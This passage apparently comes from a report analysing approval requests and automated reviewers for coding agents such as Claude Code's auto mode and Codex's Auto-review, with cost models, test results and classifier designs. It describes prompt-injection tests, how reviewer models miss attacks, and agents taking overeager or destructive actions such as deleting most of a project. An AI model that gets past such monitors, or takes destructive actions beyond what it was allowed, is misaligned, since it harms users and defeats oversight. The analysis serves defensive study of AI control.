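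Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, 25% more pull requests would not mean 25% more useful work. Someone has to review the additional code or accept the risk of merging it without review.

### How users escape the requests

Users can reduce the burden of review without a change to the vendor's default. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

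The 62% includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a project's tests and people who always work in bypass mode. The sessions that start in bypass mode are more worrying. Some may run in isolated environments where the agent can do little damage, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

Many allow rules are broad. Anthropic writes that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who have written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone with a rule has effectively approved everything. If they are shares of users with a rule, about a quarter of all users have done so.

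A strict product can therefore protect people less than a lenient one. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of Cursor who turned off its deletion protection entirely so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The share of dangerous actions that a product's approval requests prevent is roughly

$$k\times s\times h$$

where $k$ is the share of dangerous actions that would trigger a request, $s$ is the share of sessions in which users leave the requests switched on, and $h$ is the share of dangerous requests that reviewers refuse. Stricter asking raises $k$, but it can lower both $s$ and $h$.

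| | Lenient product | Strict product |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions that trigger a request ($k$) | 80% | 100% |
| Sessions with requests switched on ($s$) | 90% | 75% |
| Dangerous requests refused ($h$) | 17% | 5% |
| Dangerous actions prevented | 12.2% | 3.8% |

The values of $h$ are the rates at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands early in a session and after 50 or more requests. The other values are invented, although 75% matches the share of Claude Code sessions that don't start in bypass mode. With these numbers, the strict product would do better only if $s \times h$ fell by less than a fifth. No study has measured how all three change when a vendor makes the same agent ask more often.

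### One person supervising several agents

Developers often start another agent while one is working. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at a research organization about this. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and one had delegated small tasks to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stopped or needed an answer, and they lost track of which session was doing what. One said that with five or six agents running, he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it.

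Suppose each agent works for two minutes, then asks for approval and waits. With three agents, the person spends 36% of their time answering if each request takes 16.3 seconds, and 65% if each takes 33.2 seconds. Even if no two requests coincide and the person does nothing else, they can keep at most eight agents running at the faster speed and four at the slower one. With more agents, some are always waiting, and the person can keep up only by reading less.

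Watching everything the agents do is harder still. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an adult reads about five. One agent can write six to nine times faster than its supervisor can read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise concludes that oversight often demands more than users can keep up with.

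Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention and summarizes what each has done. In a test with 16 developers doing short coding tasks, the dashboard let them complete 63% more tasks per unit of time and supervise one more agent at their busiest. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard made it easier to see that an agent was waiting, which is a different problem from judging its proposed action.

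Heavy users of agents may also get less review from other people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents. That group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were common, so agents can't explain the whole gap. The difference between AI-written and other pull requests disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for most of the difference.

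*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organizations set a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper also recommends planting known errors among the requests to check that reviewers still catch them. Both measures would make agents less productive in the short run, but they would stop a company from counting a growing number of unread approvals as oversight.

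### When does asking pay?

An inequality can compare the costs and benefits of an approval request. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are for dangerous actions and $L$ the loss if a dangerous action goes ahead. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss per action is $pL$.

If it asks, the reviewer's time costs $c$ for every request. Reviewers refuse a share $f$ of the safe requests, and each of those refusals costs $b$. They also refuse a share $h$ of the dangerous ones, so the remaining $1-h$ still cause a loss. The expected cost is then

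$$c+(1-p)\,f\,b+p\,(1-h)\,L$$

Asking pays when this is less than $pL$. Subtracting $p(1-h)L$ from both sides gives

$$p\,h\,L>c+(1-p)\,f\,b$$

On the left is the loss that asking prevents, and on the right is what asking costs. Solving for $p$ shows how common dangerous requests must be:

$$p>\frac{c+f\,b}{h\,L+f\,b}$$

The following values give a rough idea of the result. The dollar amounts are illustrative.

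| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused ($h$) | 13.6% | Anthropic's test |
| Safe requests refused ($f$) | 8.3% | Hossain and colleagues' conventional screen |
| Cost of one review ($c$) | $0.45 | 16.3 seconds at $100 an hour |
| Cost of refusing a safe action ($b$) | $1 | Assumed |
| Loss from a dangerous action ($L$) | $50,000 | Assumed |

Asking for human approval breaks even when about one request in 12,700 is dangerous, or one every 127 days at 100 requests a day. If reviewers refuse only 5% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, the break-even point is one in 4,700, or one every 47 days.

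In an earlier example, injections produced one dangerous request every 50 days, which is one in 5,000 at 100 requests a day. Asking for approval is worth the cost if reviewers refuse 13.6% of dangerous requests, but not quite worth it if they refuse 5%. A reviewer who misses most attacks can therefore be worth having, because a single refusal may prevent a very large loss.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

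| Change | Break-even share of dangerous requests |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 12,700 |
| Getting back to work takes another 30 seconds | 1 in 5,000 |
| Refusing a safe action costs $10 | 1 in 5,300 |
| A dangerous action costs $1,000 | 1 in 250 |
| A dangerous action costs $1 million | 1 in 254,000 |

The size of the loss has by far the largest effect and is the hardest value to estimate. Among Zhong and colleagues' reports of lost or leaked files in which the outcome was known, recovery was easy in 31% and took substantial effort in 29%. The harm was permanent in the other 40%. $L$ should be an average over all these outcomes, and it should include losses to other people, such as customers whose data leaks, because a developer who considers only their own losses will ask for approval too rarely.

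The values of $h$ and $f$ come from studies of different people and requests, so no single group of reviewers is known to have had both rates. In Hossain and colleagues' own study, people with the conventional screen refused 45% of unsafe requests, though they would probably catch fewer in daily use. With $h$ at 45%, the break-even point is one in 42,000. The value of $f$ matters less. Even if reviewers never refused a safe request, the break-even point would move only from one in 12,700 to one in 15,000.

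The same method can compare two approval screens. With the same dollar values and the study's rates, the ledger is worth its extra time and refusals when more than about one request in 29,000 is dangerous.

The inequality also simplifies the benefit of review by treating every refusal of a dangerous action as preventing the whole loss. The agent may try again, and the reviewer may approve the second attempt.

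### Asking only about risky actions

The calculation so far assumes that all requests are equally likely to be dangerous, but a harness can be set to require approval only for certain actions. Before auto mode was available, the Nuro engineer in Vorwerck's article built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and one in 20,000 is dangerous. The harness can identify ten actions a day that are risky and hard to undo, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones. All other values stay the same.

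| | Ask about all 100 | Ask about the risky 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of asking per day | $53.60 | $5.36 |
| Expected loss prevented per day | $34.00 | $30.60 |
| Net benefit per day | −$19.60 | $25.24 |
| Break-even share of dangerous actions | 1 in 12,700 | 1 in 114,000 |

Asking about the other 90 actions would cost about $48 a day and prevent an expected loss of $3.40. The real advantage of asking selectively could be larger than this estimate, because actions that can't be undone tend to cause greater losses. Reviewers may also check ten requests more carefully than 100, and users have less reason to switch the requests off.

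The result depends on the harness choosing the right actions for review. If the ten requests contained only 10% of the dangerous actions, the same as picking at random, reviewing them would cost more than the harm it prevented. In this example, they need to contain at least 16% for review to be worth the cost. That threshold is low, but some dangerous actions look routine. A harness that treats "cargo build" as harmless won't request approval for a build that runs a malicious script.

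YoloFS, the file system by Zhong and colleagues, partly avoids this problem because it asks beforehand only about access that can't be undone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly proposes letting automated policies handle low-risk, reversible actions and reserving human review for actions that are irreversible, have a high impact or reach outside the organization. It also proposes human review of actions that are new or about which the system has low confidence, which would catch some cases that a fixed list misses.

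Some users already make this kind of judgment. An engineer at Gusto, another company in Vorwerck's article, uses auto mode for most work but checks each call by hand when a session can affect live infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against the mistakes the agent could make and "how catastrophic that would be". At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for its own publicity, so they aren't evidence that most teams are this careful.

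### When to check a long task

People also check an agent's work to catch ordinary mistakes before the agent builds on them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked checking only at the end, because they had to search the whole record for the error. But checking every step was tedious, and one participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself".

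Their model looks for the schedule of checks that takes the least time. It assumes that each step has some chance of going wrong, and that once a step is wrong, everything after it is wrong too. Suppose the user last confirmed step $i$ and next checks after step $j$. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time to finish the task is

$$T(i,j)=t_{\text{confirm}}+P_{\text{ok}}\,V(j)+\sum_{m=i+1}^{j}P_m\big[(m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{correct}}+(j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}}+V(m-1)\big]$$

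Here $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the chance that all the steps since the last check are correct, and $P_m$ is the chance that the first error is at step $m$. $V(i)$ is the shortest expected time from step $i$ to the end, which is the smallest value of $T(i,j)$ over all possible next checks. If the user finds an error, they look through steps $i$ to $m$ and correct the agent, which then repeats steps $m$ to $j$. A computer can find the best schedule by working backwards from the last step.

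In the formula, frequent checks add confirmation time but shorten the search for errors and reduce the work the agent has to repeat. A more accurate agent needs fewer checks, while an agent whose steps take a long time to redo needs more.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The checks reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The checks saved about 29% of the time when an error came early in the task and about 2% when it came in the middle, but they lengthened the task by 4.5% when it came late.

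The 13.54% saving appears to come only from tasks that contained an error. Each participant did six of these and one task without an error, and the number of comparisons in the analysis matches six tasks per participant. When an agent makes no mistake, extra checks can only add time. The model used success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, which give an agent about a one-in-three chance of finishing a task without an error. The saving would be smaller for a more reliable agent, although the model would then also schedule fewer checks.

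The model measures only time, so an email to the wrong person counts the same as any other step the agent has to repeat. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending it to include money and risk, and requiring checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Those checks would need to happen before the action. The model's checks happen after a step, which is early enough to correct a shopping basket but too late to stop an email.

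## How much of the reviewing can software take over?

A harness that requires human approval only for risky actions needs a way to identify them. Fixed rules do this poorly, because a command's text often doesn't show its effect. Claude Code and Codex can now use a language model instead, and the model usually also decides whether to allow the action.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that an administrator had to approve it first. Auto mode became the default on several plans on 14 August. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code have started in auto mode on every plan.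 *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this for version 2.1.322 on 12 November. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law.

Claude Code first applies the user's own rules to an action. It then allows most read-only actions and edits inside the working folder. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier. As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier examines it again, with reasoning, before deciding.

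| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. These figures are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the results of those calls and everything Claude wrote to explain them, so Claude can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When Anthropic tested including the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the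 chosen design is that if Claude cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't check whether Claude looked the number up or invented it.

A separate check scans tool results before Claude reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. The classifier also reviews Claude's instructions when Claude hands work to another agent. The second agent receives those instructions in place of the user's messages, so without this review, a task the user never requested would look authorized.

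The default rules block production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and merging pull requests that no person has approved, among many other things. They allow Claude to install packages that the project already lists. Some defaults have changed. In March, Anthropic gave pushing directly to a project's main branch as an example of what the classifier should block, but its current documentation allows this, subject to checks on what the push contains.

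When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for another approach. If repeated blocks lead Claude Code to start asking the user for approval, it resumes auto mode once the user approves an action. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

Anthropic says the classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call. The company no longer charges for these tokens on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, but separate classifier calls count as usage on Enterprise plans and API accounts. Each separate call also delays the action by a round trip to the model. Newer versions can avoid these calls by running the check on the server as part of the agent's own request.

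### How Codex's Auto-review differs

In Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers only the requests to go beyond the sandbox. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran within the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven, after which Codex found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In manual mode, the user would have faced all 720 requests. The reviewer therefore did most to reduce the demand on human attention, but the sandbox had already removed the need to review more than nine in ten actions.

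Codex's reviewer reads more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI, it normally receives the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It doesn't receive Codex's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does.

If the assistant had written the raw invoice rows into report.csv through a tool call, Anthropic's classifier could see them when reviewing the request to send the file and compare them with "summary totals only". If a script had copied the rows, the classifier would see the script but not the invoices. OpenAI's reviewer could open the file and check it, but it might also read the vendor's note, which could mislead it as it misled the assistant. Neither company has published a test of this case.

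OpenAI designed the reviewer to block leaks of private data to untrusted destinations, searches for credentials, broad weakening of security, and destructive actions likely to cause irreversible damage. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end Codex's current turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

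Auto-review isn't the default, except for models specialized in cybersecurity. OpenAI's documentation from September 2026 recommends starting with "Ask for approval", and users of the desktop app have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. According to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex version 0.146.1 applies Auto-review automatically when the user selects a cybersecurity model, and leaves the user as reviewer if Auto-review isn't available.

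At launch the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues say more powerful models were better at detecting risk and judging what the user wanted. They acknowledge that review makes Codex slower than Full Access, its bypass mode, but don't say by how much.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on real requests for usability and on mostly synthetic ones for safety.

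| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests that OpenAI's users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic injections: running outside code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% denied |
| The same, plus destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% denied |

The 99.1% measures agreement with users, who approve nearly everything. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been dangerous actions that a person had let through. The drop from 99.3% to 90.2% may also look worse than it is. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because the harm wasn't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

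In signal detection terms, the results for overeager actions imply a $d'$ of about 3.7, and Anthropic's March figures imply about 3.6. Reviewers using Hossain and colleagues' conventional screen had a $d'$ of about 1.3. The comparison favors the software, because the harmless examples used to test it were everyday actions, while Hossain and colleagues chose requests that were hard to tell apart. Still, the automated reviewers clearly don't achieve their low miss rates by refusing everything.

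### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode caught 89% of planted dangerous commands and people caught 13.6%. Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A 7 on the 10-point severity scale meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

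Harm that severe or worse, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the shares of all sessions could be quite different. Suppose 24 of every 100,000 sessions in each mode cause serious unintended harm, and the safety systems flag all of them. If the systems also flag enough harmless sessions to bring the totals to 381 in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally risky. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out or calculate a margin of error.

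Users had also chosen their mode. Auto mode was optional at the time and didn't support older models, so the manual sessions may have included less capable agents or different kinds of work. A person didn't necessarily see every command in a manual session either, because saved allow rules let many run without an approval request. The comparison is therefore with Manual mode as people use it, which is relevant to choosing a default but is weaker evidence about careful review.

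Using a model as the grader may bias the results in favour of auto mode. The classifier blocks every action it recognizes as dangerous, so any harm left in an auto mode session comes from actions that looked acceptable to a model, and a similar model grading the session may accept them too. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to judge reviews written by Claude models, warns that such evaluators can favour outputs like their own. Anthropic doesn't say which model graded the sessions or whether people checked a sample. It also doesn't say whether the grader counted clicking "approve" as an explicit request, which could greatly change the result for manual sessions.

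### A test with 72 injection scenarios

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injections in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, which Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

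| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence about auto mode because so few attacks succeeded without it. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode about two attacks to stop. The test is good evidence that these models resisted these injections, but it can't show how often the classifier would catch an injection that had already steered the agent. Repeating each scenario ten times also adds little information about new scenarios. Even with no successes in 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar ones.

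The Codex result is better evidence about automated review because the unguarded agent failed often enough for a reduction to show. Successful attacks fell from about 137 of 720 attempts to about 42, a reduction of 69%. The sandbox may account for some of that, since Full Access, the unguarded setting, removes both the sandbox and the reviewer.

Comparing the two companies is harder. The attackers had optimized the scenarios against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't in the reported results, so all the tested models faced unfamiliar attacks. But both agents used Trajectory Labs' browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' browser products. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

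Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. Anthropic never had access to some of the attacks, which makes it less likely that the classifier had merely been tuned to the examples. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate on ordinary traffic.

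*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that Johann Rehberger, an outside security researcher, claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on auto mode. This is compatible with the zero in 720, because Rehberger was looking for an attack that worked on auto mode, while Trajectory Labs used a set of attacks optimized against an older model. Real attackers can also search for an attack that works and keep using it.

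### Can one model guard another?

The obvious objection to automated review is that the guard may fail for the same reason as the agent. An injection does harm only if both fail:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{agent misled})\times P(\text{reviewer allows it}\mid\text{agent misled})$$

If the agent and its reviewer failed independently, a reviewer that missed 1% of dangerous actions would cut the harm by 99%. But by default both products use a reviewer from the same company as the agent, and text that fools one model may also fool the other. The reviewer could then miss a much larger share of the attacks that fool the agent than of attacks in general. In the Trajectory Labs test, about 31% of the successful attacks on Codex remained with Auto-review switched on, whereas the miss rate in OpenAI's own injection test was 0.7%. Shared weaknesses could explain this gap, but the tests also used different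 attacks, and some harmful actions may never have reached the reviewer.

Giving the classifier different input from the agent should make the two less likely to fail together. Anthropic's classifier can block Claude from uploading passwords to an unknown site, whatever persuaded Claude to try, because the action looks bad by itself. This works less well when the harm depends on something in the text removed from the classifier's input, such as whether a file is confidential.

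The other half of the objection is that a model lacks information the user has. Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from errors about what the user had permitted. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found a similar gap in a different task, reviewing the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Reviews by OpenCode and Claude raised fewer than 4% of the problems human reviewers had caught. In one project, the author had decided to focus on a single version of Python and ignore graphics processors for now, and Codex recommended the opposite on both. Auto mode may make such gaps harder to fill because it encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

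Fixed prohibitions don't require the model to infer what the user wants. Anthropic puts leaking data in a category the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for it. To run such a command, the user has to leave auto mode or run it themselves. But the prohibition fails if the classifier doesn't recognize that a command leaks data. A deny rule is more reliable because the harness applies it before the classifier sees the action, although rules about shell commands have the gaps described earlier.

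Sandboxes, such as the one OpenAI uses for Codex, don't depend on a model's judgment. A misled agent can't get out by itself, but a misled reviewer can approve an action that runs outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues point out that Auto-review never examines what happens inside the sandbox, and they don't claim that it protects against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxes, monitoring and separate agent identities for its own long-running agents.

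Both products can also return the decision to a person. This helps when the software reviewer wrongly blocks useful work or the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous. It doesn't help when the reviewer misses a dangerous action, because actions the reviewer allows aren't sent to a person.

The decisions a classifier returns to people may still suit them better than ordinary approval requests. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's March error rates, the classifier would block about eight of the ten, along with about 40 harmless ones. About one in six blocked actions would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. A person who saw only blocked actions would have far fewer to read and much more reason to read them carefully. No published test has measured how well people judge these cases, and a user annoyed by false alarms could approve them without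 looking.

Given the weaknesses of model guards, Willison instead wants to run agents without access to data or tools that an attacker could use to do harm. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a system meant to keep some of that access while limiting what an attacker can influence. The model that acts sees a screenshot with all untrusted content hidden. A second model can read the hidden parts but can't act. The system passes a value such as a package name from the second model to the first only if it matches the value the system has worked out from trusted sources.

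No attack succeeded in the experiments. The agent completed 86.2% of one set of tasks, compared with 18.5% for an earlier system of the same type. The user avoids approval fatigue by describing the task properly at the start, but also has to maintain a list of trusted websites and contacts. The design assumes that attackers haven't compromised those sites, and it isn't meant to catch an agent that misunderstands a harmless instruction and deletes the wrong thing.

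### What people still have to decide

With an automated reviewer, people do much of their work before the session starts. Claude Code's default settings treat only the working folder and its configured remote repositories as trusted. Organizations can add other repositories, storage and domains they trust, so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work. In Codex, users decide which folders the agent may write to and which commands may run outside the sandbox. Mistakes in these settings can do more harm than one careless approval, because they apply to every later session. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox.

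People also have to decide on exceptions. To grant one in auto mode, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't permit Claude to overwrite a branch's history, but a message that also names the branch can. The permission normally covers one action. This rule requires more thought from the user than clicking "yes", and it makes the classifier less likely to treat a vague remark as consent.

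Software can help by finding the decisions that people need to make. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an addition to Codex that looks for important choices the user never specified, changes to the plan that may need approval, and conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. In five research tasks adapted from real problems, Codex told the user about the key issues only when it had this addition. Five selected cases can't show how often the addition would help or how many trivial matters it would raise. But it asks people about what they wanted, which they can judge better than a shell command.

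Some decisions need a responsible person whatever the software recommends. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to identify where proposed work would have outside effects, such as a merge, a deployment or a change to data, and to name who owns that decision. The owner should have evidence, such as a test result, for each claim they must accept, and should form a judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation. The book also warns that naming an owner doesn't keep that person's skills up to date. Someone who rarely works on a system directly may not be able to judge a change to it when their approval is needed.

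OpenAI says that in its own use of Codex, higher-risk actions should stop for review, although Auto-review now handles some of those stops. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The auto mode classifier blocks production deployments by default, but users have to write an ask rule or switch to Manual mode to make sure the decision reaches a person.
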